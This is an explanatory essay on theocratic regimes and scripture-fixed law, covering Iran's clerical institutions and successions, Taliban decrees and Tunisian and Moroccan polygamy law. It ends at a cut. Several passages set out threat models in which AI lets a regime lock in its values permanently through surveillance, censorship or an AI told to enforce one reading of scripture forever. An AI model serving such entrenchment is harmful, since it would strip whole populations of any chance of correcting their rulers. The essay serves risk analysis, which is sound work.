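# Theocratic regimes, scripture-fixed values and the risk of religious value lock-in

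## What theocracy and value lock-in mean

A theocracy is a state where clerics hold the highest authority or rulers trace that authority to God through a sacred text. Value lock-in occurs when one set of values controls the future and is very unlikely ever to give way to another. A government that believes God has already settled how people should live has a reason to make its rules permanent, and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may supply the means. Several such governments have changed rules they once presented as God's, which bears on how serious the risk is.

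The Jewish historian Flavius Josephus coined the word "theocracy" in the first century for the government of his own people, which he thought was not a monarchy, oligarchy or democracy. Later writers have applied it to very different states. The legal scholar Ran Hirschl reserves the term "pure theocracy" for a state whose supreme religious leader is also its highest political leader and whose law counts as divine revelation. His examples in *Theocracy* are Mahdist Sudan and the community Muhammad founded in seventh-century Arabia. In Sudan, Muhammad Ahmad proclaimed himself the Mahdi, a divinely guided redeemer, and made loyalty to himself a condition of true belief. His state lasted from 1884 until 1898, when a British commander defeated his successor. Hirschl thinks pure theocracies have since disappeared, leaving a range of mixed arrangements.

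### Four arrangements of religion and state

**Clerics govern.** The Papal States, the Italian territories that popes ruled as sovereigns until 1870, are the clearest historical case, and Vatican City is their small successor. Hirschl calls the Vatican an "ecclesiocracy", meaning that a religious institution runs the state but its leaders do not claim that their laws are revelations. Clerics also govern Afghanistan under the Taliban, whose leader is a religious scholar and has the final say. They govern Iran too, at least on paper. Its 1979 constitution places a cleric, the supreme leader, above an elected president and parliament. He appoints the six clerics on the twelve-member Guardian Council, which reviews legislation before it takes effect. Article 4 requires every law to rest on "Islamic criteria" and has those six clerics decide whether it does.

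Hirschl himself, however, treats Iran as the model "constitutional theocracy", a state in which political figures hold power under a constitution and may not pass laws that offend religious doctrine. Iran does have elections and something close to a constitutional court. But Hirschl's definition puts power in the hands of politicians "rather than in the religious leadership", which fits Iran badly because a cleric commands its armed forces.

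Events in 2026 have made it harder to tell who governs Iran in practice. On 28 February a US-Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Mojtaba Khamenei has not appeared in public since the strike and communicates through written messages and deputies. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026), an opinion article by an Iran analyst at the International Crisis Group, nonetheless describes him as consolidating power. But Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader* (2026) reported in mid-November that six men from a council of generals and bureaucrats were dominating decisions. If that account is right, Iran has something closer to military government under a clerical constitution.

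**A ruler governs with clerical approval.** Saudi Arabia is the main example. Its king is not a cleric, but the dynasty has long relied on the ulama, the class of Muslim religious scholars, to endorse its rule and staff its courts. Article 1 of the Basic Law of 1992 declares the Quran and the Sunna, the Prophet's recorded example, to be the country's constitution. Article 23 commits the state to carrying out sharia, which is God's law as Muslims understand it. Saudi Arabia is therefore a theocracy in terms of where its rulers say their authority comes from, even though clerics do not rule it. The monarchy has also kept some matters outside the clerics' control. Graduates of sharia colleges usually fill the ordinary courts, but a separate commission appointed by the trade ministry settles commercial disputes. Hirschl judges that this has effectively exempted finance, banking and corporate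 capital from religious rules.

**Religious law applies under lay government.** Afghanistan had this arrangement between its two periods of Taliban rule. The 2004 constitution forbade any law contrary to Islam and let judges apply the Hanafi school of Islamic law when neither the constitution nor statutes covered a case. It also gave women the right to vote and hold office, and had the president appoint the supreme court. Hirschl's term "constitutional theocracy" fits this kind of state better than it fits Iran. The broader term "religious-law state" covers any state that applies law drawn from a sacred text, whether or not clerics govern. It includes Iran, Saudi Arabia, and Afghanistan under both the republic and the Taliban.

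A state can have an official religion without being a theocracy or a religious-law state. England, for example, has an established church, but Parliament may pass laws that contradict the Church's teaching. Hirschl describes this sort of recognition as largely ceremonial.

The boundaries are loose, and a country can cross them quickly. Afghanistan went from clerical rule to lay government in 2001 and back in 2021, both times by force, while most of its people kept the same religion and scripture.

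### The text and its interpreter

A sacred text can stay the same for centuries while the people who interpret it change. *Sermon 125*, which Shia tradition attributes to Ali, Muhammad's cousin and son-in-law, is an early statement of this point. Some of Ali's followers had condemned him for letting men arbitrate a dispute that they believed only God should decide. Ali replied that he had named the Quran as arbitrator, but that the Quran is a book between two covers that "does not speak" and needs human beings to interpret it.

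The authorised interpreter is the person or body whose reading of scripture is binding. Muslim jurists distinguish sharia, the divine law itself, from fiqh, the rules that human jurists derive from it. They can therefore revise fiqh without conceding that God's law has changed.

Tunisia and Morocco had the same Quranic verses on polygamy but different men with authority to interpret them, and they adopted opposite laws. Verse 4:3 allows a man to marry two, three or four women, but only one if he fears he cannot treat them justly. Verse 4:129 warns men that they can never treat their wives equally. Tunisia's Personal Status Code of 1956 abolished polygamy, and Reset DOC's *Polygamy and Family Law* traces the ban to a reading of the two verses together, in which the Quran implicitly forbids a second marriage because its condition can never be met. President Habib Bourguiba defended the ban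 with modern readings of this kind rather than traditional legal argument, according to Islamic Law Blog's *Codifying Polygamy in the 1957 Moroccan Mudawwana* (2017). Morocco, where the same Maliki school of law prevails, wrote polygamy into its own family code a year later.

Bourguiba's ban on polygamy was a revision, meaning a lasting change in what a regime or church requires, permits or punishes, whether or not it admits the change. The ban has lasted seventy years, but Annahar's *Polygamy resurfaces in Tunisia* reports that a member of parliament has called for lifting it, the first time anyone has raised the matter there since 1956.

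Much therefore depends on who appoints the interpreter. In *The Theocratic Challenge to Constitution Drafting in Post-Conflict States*, Hirschl observes that theocratic government rests on the rule of God rather than the rule of law, and he asks who should have the ultimate authority to interpret the divine text, and on what grounds. Many governments have decided to choose the interpreter themselves. In a summary of his work, Rorotoko's *Constitutional Theocracy* (2010), Hirschl argues that making a religion official helps the state control it, because the state then picks the religion's official jurists, even though the move can look like surrender to the religion.

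Egypt supports his view only in part. A 1980 constitutional amendment made the principles of sharia the main source of legislation, but the government appointed the judges who interpreted that clause, and they read it moderately. The government also appointed the head of al-Azhar, Cairo's centre of Islamic learning. After the Muslim Brotherhood came to power, its constitution of December 2012 kept the clause and added an article defining "principles" in the technical vocabulary of traditional Islamic law, which left judges less room for interpretation. A new constitution removed nearly all of the 2012 additions in 2014. The text of the Quran did not change and the sharia clause stayed in place throughout, while the two sides fought over who would interpret the clause and by what method.

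### Value lock-in

A value is locked in only when its replacement has become very unlikely for as long as anyone can foresee. A rule can last a thousand years without being locked in, if each generation happens to keep it but the next could still drop it. The definition covers good and bad values, whether religious or not, so a secular ideology or a liberal constitution could also be locked in.

No past government has come close to locking in its values permanently, because every government has depended on people. Rulers die, officials and soldiers sometimes refuse orders, and children do not copy their parents' beliefs exactly. Writers on AI think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do, could end this dependence. Riedel (2021) argues in *Value lock-in notes* that an AGI with stable goals would be technically able to fix those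 goals permanently. If machines could also do almost every task at least as well as people, those goals could direct most of what happened afterwards. This argument assumes that an AGI's goals can be made stable. Althaus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that AI could strengthen surveillance, propaganda and censorship until internal resistance became hopeless, and that life extension or the copying of a brain into a computer could let a dictator rule indefinitely.

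Lock-in can matter even if it doesn't cover the whole world. Althaus and colleagues think fanatical ideologies are more likely to die out than to conquer the world, but they also take seriously an intermediate future in which several powers coexist and a fanatical regime permanently controls part of the world. For people living under that regime, this might differ little from worldwide lock-in.

### Three separate questions

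The risk of religious value lock-in breaks down into three questions:

- Are values that a regime ties to scripture harder to revise than other values?
- Are they easier to encode permanently, for instance by writing them into an AI system that enforces them?
- What would a theocratic regime forbid or enforce if it dominated the world?

Historians can answer much of the question about revision, because theocracies and churches have left records of what they changed, how long it took and what pressure it required. The question about encoding is different, because it depends on whether values can be stated precisely enough for a machine to apply them, and on whether anyone could alter the machine later.

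A regime's values might therefore be easy to revise but also easy to encode in an AI, or the reverse. Suppose that a state's clerics have often reinterpreted their text under pressure, so its values are easy to revise. If its present rulers instruct an AI to enforce today's reading and ignore later ones, that flexibility ends immediately, and the long record of reinterpretation would not prevent this. Conversely, a state may refuse every revision while its rules depend on the judgment of a few old men who have never written down how they decide hard cases. Its values would then be hard to revise but also hard to encode.

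A written scripture is finite, public and already fixed, but rulers who wanted to make its values permanent through AI would still have to encode an interpretation of it, or an interpreter. An AI told simply to enforce the Quran, for example, would have to decide whether verse 4:129 cancels the permission for polygamy in 4:3, a question that Tunisia and Morocco answered differently from the same text.

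The answer to the question about worldwide rule depends on what the values are, including what they demand of outsiders. Some religious law is meant only for believers. Jewish law, for example, has a few general norms for all humanity and a much larger body of law that binds only Jews. Hirschl recounts that this distinction fascinated the seventeenth-century founders of international law. A regime could hold such values rigidly and still have little to impose on outsiders. Other values apply to everyone, and the worst of them would include the wish for endless punishment of the wicked, which Althaus and colleagues asked about in a survey of the public.

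All three questions have to be asked about particular regimes, schools and offices. Bourguiba's lawyers and the drafters of Morocco's code were Muslims reading the same verses, so findings about either group can't be generalized to Islam as a whole.

### How much of the world such states govern

Theocratic states have a small share of the world's population and a smaller share of its economic output, though the figures depend on the definition. Althaus and colleagues count only three authoritarian states as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, Afghanistan and North Korea. Together these states have about 2 percent of the world's population and 0.5 percent of its GDP. Althaus and colleagues define fanaticism as a combination of absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil camps, and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

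This is their own classification, and they say that they are not experts on the countries and that reasonable observers will disagree. It also isn't a count of theocracies, since one of the three states, North Korea, has a secular ideology. Without North Korea's 26 million people, the population figure for the two religious states is roughly 1.7 percent. The reasons they give for including Iran predate the 2026 war and still list Ali Khamenei as leader.

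Including Saudi Arabia would change the GDP share the most. Althaus and colleagues don't count it, and mention it only in a note as an absolute monarchy with a $1.1 trillion economy. That is about twice the combined output of the three states they count. A count of theocracies rather than fanatical regimes would include Saudi Arabia and give a GDP share about three times as large.

The population figure grows much more if it counts religious law instead of fanaticism. Hirschl (2010) estimated in *Constitutional Theocracy* that about one billion people, roughly one in seven at the time, lived in countries or provinces with key elements of constitutional theocracy. The estimate is old, and it includes places such as the northern Nigerian states that have adopted Islamic criminal law, although Nigeria has no official religion. It measures how widely religious law applies, and gives little indication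 of how many governments would want to fix that law for ever.

For lock-in through AI, a state's access to the technology matters more than its population. Althaus and colleagues think it "next to impossible" for the most fanatical regimes to catch up with the leading developers, and they point to the Taliban, who have cut off the internet across large areas of Afghanistan to prevent immorality. But they think a regime that could never build an advanced AI system might still steal one from a more open society, much as earlier dictatorships took military technology they had not invented.

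## Iran: clerics who can suspend religious law

Iran's constitution forbids any amendment to the Islamic character of the state. Yet Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who led the 1979 revolution and became the first supreme leader, ruled that the government may suspend even the pilgrimage to Mecca when the country's interests require it. Iran's rulers can therefore change religious rules quite freely, but Iranians cannot lawfully abolish the clerical office that makes the changes.

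### The guardianship of the jurist

Most Iranians are, at least officially, Twelver Shia Muslims. Twelvers believe the twelfth Imam, the last rightful successor of Muhammad, went into hiding in the ninth century and will one day return. Until then, qualified scholars answer religious questions in his place. Shia jurists also gave scholars a limited guardianship over orphans, religious endowments and other matters that had no protector. Few jurists thought this guardianship extended to ruling a country.

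In early 1970, while in exile in Najaf, Iraq, Khomeini gave thirteen lectures to seminary students, who recorded them on cassettes. In the resulting book, *Islamic Government*, he argues roughly that God gave laws on taxation, punishment and defence that only a government can carry out. He says God did not mean these laws to lapse when the Imam disappeared, so someone must govern, and the right person is a just jurist, because he knows the law. Khomeini gives such a jurist the same authority to govern that the Prophet had, though not the Prophet's spiritual rank. This doctrine is called the guardianship of the jurist, or *velayat-e faqih*.

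Clerical critics mostly dispute the last two steps. They accept that God's law still binds believers, but deny that knowing the law entitles a man to command an army, or that anyone can hold the Imam's political authority while he is absent. Abu al-Qasim al-Khoei, who led the Najaf seminary for about two decades, rejected the doctrine. The doctrine is one school's answer to an old Shia question, and many senior Shia scholars have never accepted it.

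The first official draft of the 1979 constitution left the doctrine out, and an assembly dominated by clerics added it. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, a clerical veto over legislation prepared the way. One speaker in the assembly argued that people need not obey laws that jurists had not endorsed, so parliament's acts should have no force without the jurists' approval. The assembly accepted this and then made a supreme jurist the leader of the state.

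### How a bill becomes law

The Constitute Project's *Iran (Islamic Republic of) 1979 (rev. 1989)* gives the constitution as it stands after its one revision. Article 5 assigns leadership to a just and pious jurist while the Imam is hidden. Article 4, which requires every law to rest on Islamic criteria, covers the constitution's own articles too. A bill takes this route:

1. Parliament passes the bill and sends it to the Guardian Council, which has ten days to review it and can ask for ten more.
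2. The Council's six clerics vote on whether the bill agrees with Islam. All twelve members, six of whom are lawyers, vote on whether it agrees with the constitution.
3. If either vote goes against the bill, the Council returns it to parliament, which can amend it.
4. If parliament and the Council remain deadlocked, the Expediency Council meets on the supreme leader's order and settles the matter.

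The supreme leader has influence over every stage after the first. He chooses the six clerics and appoints the head of the judiciary, who nominates the lawyers from whom parliament elects the other six members. He also appoints the whole Expediency Council.

The Supreme Leader formally answers to the Assembly of Experts, an elected body of clerics that chooses the leader and can dismiss him if he becomes incapable or is found to lack the qualifications for office, though it has never done so. But the Guardian Council, whose clerics the leader appoints, supervises elections to the Assembly and vets the candidates.

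Article 177 protects the arrangement from amendment. To revise the constitution, the leader must first issue an edict saying what should change. A special council drafts the text, the leader signs it, and voters approve it in a referendum. Some provisions are "unalterable" even through this process, including the Islamic basis of all laws, the official religion and the leadership of the jurist. The list doesn't include Article 177 itself, but amending that article to remove the protections would still require the leader's edict and signature.

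The unalterable provisions also include the "democratic character of the government". Yet the Guardian Council, which has the authority to interpret the constitution, has disqualified candidates in large numbers. The body that interprets the constitution can therefore take away much of a clause's force, even if nobody may amend it.

Khomeini had argued against binding later generations. When he returned from exile in February 1979, he told a crowd at Tehran's main cemetery that even if their fathers had voted for the monarchy, those fathers had no right to decide their children's fate. Ten years later, the revised constitution bound future Iranians in the way he had objected to.

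### The labour bill and Khomeini's ruling

The fourth step in the list, the Expediency Council, did not exist until 1988. It came out of a quarrel over a labour bill.

In the 1980s, parliament wanted to regulate working hours, pay and insurance, but the Guardian Council objected. Traditional fiqh, or jurists' law, treats employment as a contract between two parties, and the Council's clerics doubted that the state could dictate its terms. In late 1987 the labour minister tried to get around their objection by asking Khomeini whether the government could impose conditions on employers who used public services such as electricity and roads.

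Iran Data Portal's *Admonition to Ayatollah Khamenei on the Limits of the Valiye Faqih's Authority* collects the exchange that followed. On 7 December Khomeini answered that the government could impose such conditions. The Guardian Council asked what he meant, because some people read his answer as permission to override contracts that Islamic law recognised. Khomeini replied that the government could charge for its resources and services in all areas under its control, with or without Islamic conditions.

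Ali Khamenei, then Iran's president, tried to calm the dispute in a Friday sermon on 1 January 1988. He defended the ruling as fair, arguing that the government could require an employer who relies on public ports and roads to treat his workers decently. But he said the government could impose only conditions within accepted Islamic law. He dismissed talk of overriding the traditional rules on sharecropping as a rumour spread by people with an agenda.

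Khomeini rebuked Khamenei five days later, writing in Iran Data Portal's *Letter to President Khamenei* (1988) that this interpretation completely contradicted what Khomeini had said. If the government could act only within Islam's secondary commands, he argued, it could not conscript soldiers, collect customs duties, control currency, fix prices, or take a house that stood in the way of a road. He took it for granted that nobody would accept this. He concluded that government must be a primary command, a branch of the Prophet's absolute authority, and rank above all secondary commands, "even prayer and fasting and the hajj".

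Khomeini then wrote that the government could demolish a mosque to build a road, close mosques when necessary, and cancel contracts it had made with its own people if those contracts harmed the country or Islam. It could also temporarily stop the hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, which he called one of the most important divine practices. He added that even if sharecropping contracts did disappear, as the supposed rumour had it, the government would be within its rights.

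Press coverage made the ruling sound even broader. The Los Angeles Times' *Asserting His Authority, Khomeini Rewrites Koran* quoted Khomeini as saying that the government could stop any religious law if it felt this was correct. In the translations of the letter, the government may prevent an action only if it is contrary to the interests of Islam, and only for as long as it remains so. But this condition is weak because the government decides whether it is met.

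Khomeini set up the Expediency Council a month later, in February 1988, to rule on bills that parliament and the Guardian Council could not agree on. It soon took on other work. When Prime Minister Mir-Hossein Mousavi tried to resign later that year, he complained in *Letter by Prime Minister Mousavi Explaining Resignation to President Khamenei* that the Council had postponed a dispute over his ministers and that "various councils" were eroding the government's authority. The labour bill finally became law in 1990, with the Expediency Council's approval.

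### Flexible rules, protected rulers

Khomeini's ruling is an expediency override, a rule that lets the authorities set aside a religious command for the public or state interest (*maslaha* in Arabic). The Expediency Council has used it to change laws long established in fiqh. In 2003, for instance, it approved a bill over the Guardian Council's objection that raised the blood money (the compensation an offender owes for a killing) for Jewish, Christian and Zoroastrian men to the same level as for Muslim men. The reform did not cover Baha'is, whose religion the state does not recognise, and the amount for women stayed at half that for men.

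Governments can change a religious rule more easily by overriding it than by reinterpreting it. To defend a ban on polygamy, Tunisia's president had to rely on a reading of the Quran, and other Muslims could dispute that reading. Under Khomeini's ruling, officials can override a command just by deciding that it is harming the state. Overrides are also easier to reverse, as the hijab dispute below illustrates, because officials leave the command intact and can go back to enforcing it without admitting a mistake.

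The ruling also makes the leader harder to challenge on religious grounds. If God's law limits the government, as Khamenei said in his sermon, a scholar can accuse the leader of breaking it. Khomeini's reply weakened that objection, because a leader who closes a mosque is now exercising a religious power that outranks the duty to pray there. The revised constitution that voters approved in 1989 added the word "absolute" to its description of the leader's guardianship. Khamenei, whom Khomeini had corrected for describing the government's powers too narrowly, was the first to hold the office under that wording.

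Iran's authorities don't have to use the override. In 2003 parliament voted to join the United Nations convention on discrimination against women, but the Guardian Council rejected the bill, and the Expediency Council has left it unresolved ever since. A change goes through when the leader and his appointees want it or at least tolerate it. Popular pressure matters to the extent that it makes them think refusing would endanger the state.

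### The successions of 1989 and 2026

The regime has also changed its rules about who may lead. The 1979 constitution required the leader to be a marja, a Shia cleric of the highest rank, whose rulings believers may choose to follow. Khomeini's chosen heir, Hussein-Ali Montazeri, met this condition. But Montazeri protested against the mass execution of political prisoners in 1988, and Khomeini forced him out in March 1989. No obvious candidate remained who had both the rank and a commitment to Khomeini's system. Khomeini then wrote that the leader did not need to be a marja.

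The revised Article 109 dropped the requirement. Candidates must have enough scholarship to issue fatwas (rulings on religious questions), along with piety, courage and political ability. If several candidates qualify, the one with better legal and political judgment takes precedence.

Khomeini died on 3 June 1989, before voters had approved the new text, but the Assembly of Experts chose Khamenei the next day. In his letter of the previous year, Khomeini had addressed him as "Hojjat al-Islam", a mid-ranking clerical title. In a recording of the Assembly's session that leaked in 2018, Khamenei objects that he is not qualified. Voters ratified the change in July.

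Some senior clerics questioned Khamenei's credentials when he took power. In 1994 the Society of Seminary Teachers of Qom, an influential clerical body, named him as one of seven men whom believers could follow as a marja, which gave him religious standing to match his office.

His son's rise was similar but faster. The Assembly of Experts appointed Mojtaba Khamenei about a week after the strike of 28 February 2026 that killed his father (Hafezi and McDowall, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, 2026). Mojtaba had never held a government post. He too had been a hojatoleslam until officials presented him as an ayatollah on his appointment (AFP, *Mojtaba Khamenei*, Space War). That title typically belongs to scholars who have studied and taught for decades (CNN, *What the title "Ayatollah" means in Iran's leadership and politics*, 2026).

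The campaign to make Mojtaba Khamenei a marja began on 29 November. NEWSru.co.il's *Десятки шиитских богословов признали Моджтабу Хаменеи высшим духовным авторитетом* (2026) reported that three senior clerics issued handwritten notes that day, replying to followers of his dead father who had asked whether they could now follow the son. Two days later, Anadolu's *İran'da en az 25 din alimi Mücteba Hamaney'i taklit mercii olarak tanıdı* (2026) reported that at least 25 clerics had recognised him, including members of the Assembly that had chosen him as leader. On 2 December the board of the Qom Society, which had also endorsed his father, declared him a marja. By 6 December the published list of supporters had 41 names.

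Two leading marjas had died just before this. Press TV's *Grand Ayatollah Shobeiri Zanjani passes away at age of 98* (2026) reported the first death in September, and Press TV's *Leader hails deceased Grand Ayatollah Vahid Khorasani as pillar of seminary education* (2026) the second in November. Both had been on the 1994 list alongside Ali Khamenei. Their deaths left many believers looking for a new authority and fewer men in Qom with the standing to object.

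In both successions, political office came before religious rank. The Qom Society recognised Ali Khamenei as a marja five years after he took office, and his son Mojtaba after nine months. *Unseen for nine months* (Stephen N R, 2026) lists the Society's board's reasons for endorsing Mojtaba: his studies under senior scholars, more than 25 years of teaching advanced courses, and his selection as supreme leader. The last reason is openly political. The teaching record is a more ordinary qualification, though he has none of the major published works that a marja usually has.

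Rank also brings income, because Shia believers pay a religious tax called *khums* to the marja they follow. As clerics were announcing their support, the Fars news agency published a khums receipt bearing a seal attributed to Mojtaba and reported that people could now pay the tax to his office.

But the state cannot make someone a marja by announcing it. Several marjas can exist at once, each believer chooses whom to follow, and no one has the authority to appoint them. Hassan Javaheri, a prominent teacher in Najaf who was on the state media's list, has denied supporting Mojtaba and called the report "a pure lie", according to Gooya News' *«دروغ محض است»* (2026). Javaheri said that people had come to ask for his endorsement and he had refused. In his view, election under Iran's constitution does not make a man a marja, and Mojtaba is not yet a *mujtahid*, a jurist who can derive rulings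 independently, though he might become one if he went on studying and teaching.

Javaheri's objection could have constitutional consequences. Article 109 requires the leader to have the scholarship needed to issue fatwas, and Article 111 requires the Assembly of Experts to dismiss a leader who turns out to have lacked a qualification from the start. There is no sign that the Assembly will do so. Both successions suggest that Qom's official bodies adjust a leader's clerical rank to fit his office, but scholars beyond the state's reach can still refuse to recognize that rank.

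The leader's office may no longer hold the power that the clerics are endorsing. According to AFP, Mojtaba's ties to the Revolutionary Guards, the ideological wing of Iran's armed forces, may have been crucial to his selection. By July, Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) was describing a group of military, clerical and civilian figures who made decisions together.

Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Guards, is now secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence and security policy. He has recently placed conservative allies in posts dealing with energy, infrastructure, food and the economy, well beyond a security council's usual business. However, NEWSru.co.il reported on 6 December that Iran's foreign minister had still not met Mojtaba but insisted that Mojtaba "controls everything". Nobody has released a new photograph or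 recording of Mojtaba since the war began, so outsiders can't check the claim.

If generals now decide when the state's interest outweighs a religious command, they have taken over a power that Khomeini justified by the jurist's knowledge of religious law. Clerics' endorsements would then be more valuable to them, because the constitution still requires the supreme leader to be a jurist.

### Compulsory hijab as a test

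Iran has required women to cover their hair and wear loose clothing since the early 1980s. The rule has become a public symbol of the Islamic Republic, so a lasting drop in enforcement would be a significant revision even if the law were not repealed.

Mahsa Amini, 22, died in custody on 16 September 2022 after the morality police detained her over her headscarf. Her death set off protests across the country. Security forces killed more than 500 people and arrested thousands, according to AP's *Iran hesitates to enforce headscarf rules amid war, economic pressures* (2026), but the authorities then relaxed enforcement of the headscarf rules to keep the peace.

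Parliament responded in September 2023 by approving a harsher law, a hijab and chastity bill, for a three-year trial. The bill set heavy fines, prison terms for some offences, and penalties for businesses that served unveiled women. It also provided for surveillance cameras to identify offenders, and the police were already using facial recognition for this. The Guardian Council sent the bill back for changes and approved it a year later. The law was due to take effect in December 2024.

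The law never took effect. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that the text was ambiguous and needed review, and the Supreme National Security Council told parliament to hold it back. Under Article 123, the president must sign legislation that has passed, so shelving the law bypassed the ordinary procedure. The council's decisions take effect only when the supreme leader confirms them, so Ali Khamenei probably at least consented, although he had long called for firm enforcement.

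In the labour dispute, the override saved a bill that the Guardian Council's clerics had rejected, whereas here it stopped one they had approved. In both cases the state's interest outweighed the clerics' judgment of what Islam required.

Daily life has changed much more than the law, though not steadily. Police announced renewed hijab patrols in July 2023, and in April 2024 a campaign called the Noor plan returned morality police and their vans to the streets and led to many arrests. In June 2026, Kaviani's *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* found that the patrols had largely disappeared again and that uncovered hair was common. Karimi and Lister's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026) reported that unveiled women appeared at pro-government rallies and on state media during the fighting earlier that year. One woman in her thirties told AP that she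 had gone to a government office without a headscarf, although officials normally enforce the rule strictly there.

The authorities have since pushed back, mainly by punishing businesses. They closed at least seven cafés and restaurants in Tehran on one day in July, and ten cafés in South Khorasan province. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran targets cafes, theaters in widening hijab and cultural crackdown* reports that the campaign spread to theatres, where officials also objected to "vulgar" music and to actors touching on stage. In November, police in Baharestan county inspected 16 businesses, sealed three and sent closure notices to seven more, according to IranWire's *Police Shut Down Local Cafes in Baharestan Over Mandated Hijab* (2026). The police commander cited missing licences as well as breaches of the "Islamic code", so these figures don't measure hijab enforcement alone.

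Officials who tolerate unveiled women have given practical reasons and have not argued that Islam permits going unveiled. Gholam Ali Haddad Adel, the supreme leader's father-in-law, said in September that the state could not take on the issue as it should "because of wartime conditions". Hossein Taeb, the new head of the Basij militia, told commanders to handle the issue without damaging internal cohesion. They had reason to be cautious, because protests over a currency collapse in January had grown into nationwide marches against the regime, and the crackdown killed thousands.

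Whether this counts as revision depends on how long it lasts. The state has changed what it punishes by withdrawing the patrols, but it has brought them back before. It has also kept the underlying law, and its stated reason for restraint would no longer apply once the war and the threat of unrest ended. Many women who have lived for years without a headscarf may refuse to wear one again, and their refusal probably protects the change better than any government concession.

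### What Iranians believe

If most Iranians shared their rulers' religious views, the state would need little force to preserve those views. The available surveys give sharply different estimates of how many do, so the number is hard to establish.

Iran's 2016 census recorded more than 99 percent of the population as Muslim. In 2020 the World Values Survey, an international academic project, interviewed about 1,500 people in Iran face to face, and more than nine in ten identified as Muslim. GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands, used an anonymous online questionnaire the same year and got a very different result. In *Iranians' Attitudes Toward Religion* (2020), Ammar Maleki and Pooyan Tamimi Arab reported that only 32 percent identified as Shia and 5 percent as Sunni. Another 22 percent chose none of the listed religions or beliefs and 9 percent called themselves atheists, though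 78 percent believed in God.

Each method has a serious weakness. Iran can punish people for leaving Islam, so people interviewed in person have good reason to give the safe answer. GAMAAN avoided this problem by letting people answer anonymously, but it had to recruit them through social media and messaging apps. About 50,000 people took part, most of them inside Iran, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the literate adult population on characteristics such as age, sex, education and past voting. However, people who dislike the regime may have been more willing to take part than others of the same age and education, and weighting cannot fully correct for that.

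The GAMAAN data are hard to interpret. About 8 percent of respondents identified as Zoroastrian, the main religion of Iran before Islam. That would be several million people, but the 2011 census counted about 25,000. Maleki and Tamimi Arab suggest that many chose the label to express attachment to pre-Islamic Iran. If so, some of the people who declined to call themselves Shia may also have been rejecting the state's version of Islam, in which case the survey overstates the loss of faith.

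The evidence on religious government is more consistent. In GAMAAN's survey, 68 percent wanted religious rules kept out of legislation and 72 percent opposed compulsory hijab. A 2023 survey by Iran's culture ministry, leaked to Persian-language media in 2024, found that about 73 percent favoured separating religion from the state, up from about 31 percent in 2015. About 85 percent thought Iranians had become less religious over the previous five years. People answering a government ministry had a strong incentive to understate such views, so the ministry's figures are harder to dismiss than GAMAAN's.

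## Afghanistan under the Taliban: rule by one leader's decrees

Iran's constitution divides religious authority among councils and defines their powers. The Taliban, who retook Afghanistan in August 2021, have no constitution or parliament. Their leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, rules by decree from the southern city of Kandahar. His ban on schooling for girls after the sixth grade is a useful case for studying what keeps a religious rule in force, because leading Muslim scholars and some of his own officials reject it.

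### How the emirate makes law

The Taliban call their state the Islamic Emirate. Hibatullah, its emir, has the title *Amir al-Mu'minin*, or Commander of the Faithful. The movement's leadership council chose him in 2016, when the Taliban were still insurgents, after a US drone strike killed his predecessor. Clark (2026) concludes in *Inside the Islamic Emirate's Penal Code* that Hibatullah now holds all executive, legislative and judicial authority. She thinks this is the first time scholars of the Hanafi school, which most Afghans follow, have run a country and legislated as they wished.

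Taliban officials present obedience to the emir as a religious duty. In July 2026 the higher education minister, Neda Mohammad Nadeem, said people must obey a legitimate Islamic leader in all matters, according to Ariana News' *Higher Education Minister says obedience to legitimate Islamic leader required* (2026).

The emirate justifies its decrees with Hanafi fiqh. The republic it overthrew also fell back on Hanafi law, but it borrowed from other Islamic schools and international human rights law too. The Taliban's justice ministry says it uses only the Quran, the Prophet's example and authoritative Hanafi books. In a statement of 27 January 2026, which Clark quotes, the ministry argued that every article of its laws has a source in sharia, so any objection to them is "an objection to sharia" and a crime. This argument removes the usual distinction between sharia and fiqh, so a scholar can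 no longer say the emir's jurists have made a mistake without seeming to fault God.

According to the legal website Supreme Court Observer, officials in practice also use parts of the 1964 constitution to fill administrative gaps, and Pashtunwali, the customary code of the Pashtuns, shapes everyday government.

A Ministry for the Propagation of Virtue and the Prevention of Vice enforces morals. *Policing Public Morality* traces the institution to a directorate that King Nader Khan introduced in 1929. The mujahedin government of 1992 to 1996 set up a ministry for the same purpose, and the first Taliban emirate took it over.

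There is no agreed count of the decrees. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, gives the highest figure, at least 470 between August 2021 and December 2025, according to KabulNow's *UN: Taliban have issued at least 470 decrees since August 2021* (2025). OCHA was interested in how the decrees affected aid work, and it classed 79 of them as aimed specifically at women and girls. The U.S. Institute of Peace counted more than 118 decrees aimed at women and girls after three years of Taliban rule, Amu TV reported. UN Women Australia's *Five years after the Taliban takeover* puts the number of these decrees at over 100 after five years.

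These figures are incompatible unless the counters defined "decree" differently. Fazl Ahmad Manawi, a former justice minister, cites a different total in *سرزمین فرمان‌ها و ملتِ فرمان‌بردار* (2026), of 251 restrictive decrees, procedures and written or spoken orders by the end of 2025. He does not say who counted them, but he specifies that they come from the whole Taliban administration. None of the totals therefore shows how many orders Hibatullah issued himself.

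### The 2024 law on virtue and vice

Hibatullah endorsed the Propagation of Virtue and Prevention of Vice Law in July 2024. Afghanistan Analysts Network's *The Propagation of Virtue and Prevention of Vice Law* (2024) contains the full text in English. The law's 35 articles apply to everyone living in Afghanistan, but not to Muslims elsewhere.

Article 13 requires women to cover their whole body and face to prevent *fitna*, disorder that may lead to sin. It treats a woman's voice as something to conceal when she sings or recites aloud in a gathering. A woman who leaves home on urgent business must hide her voice, face and body. Drivers may not carry a woman who is uncovered or without a *mahram*, a close male relative.

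The law forbids men from trimming their beards shorter than the width of a fist, and men and women must pray on time. It also bans neckties, friendship with non-Muslims, the Persian new year, and pictures of living things on phones and computers.

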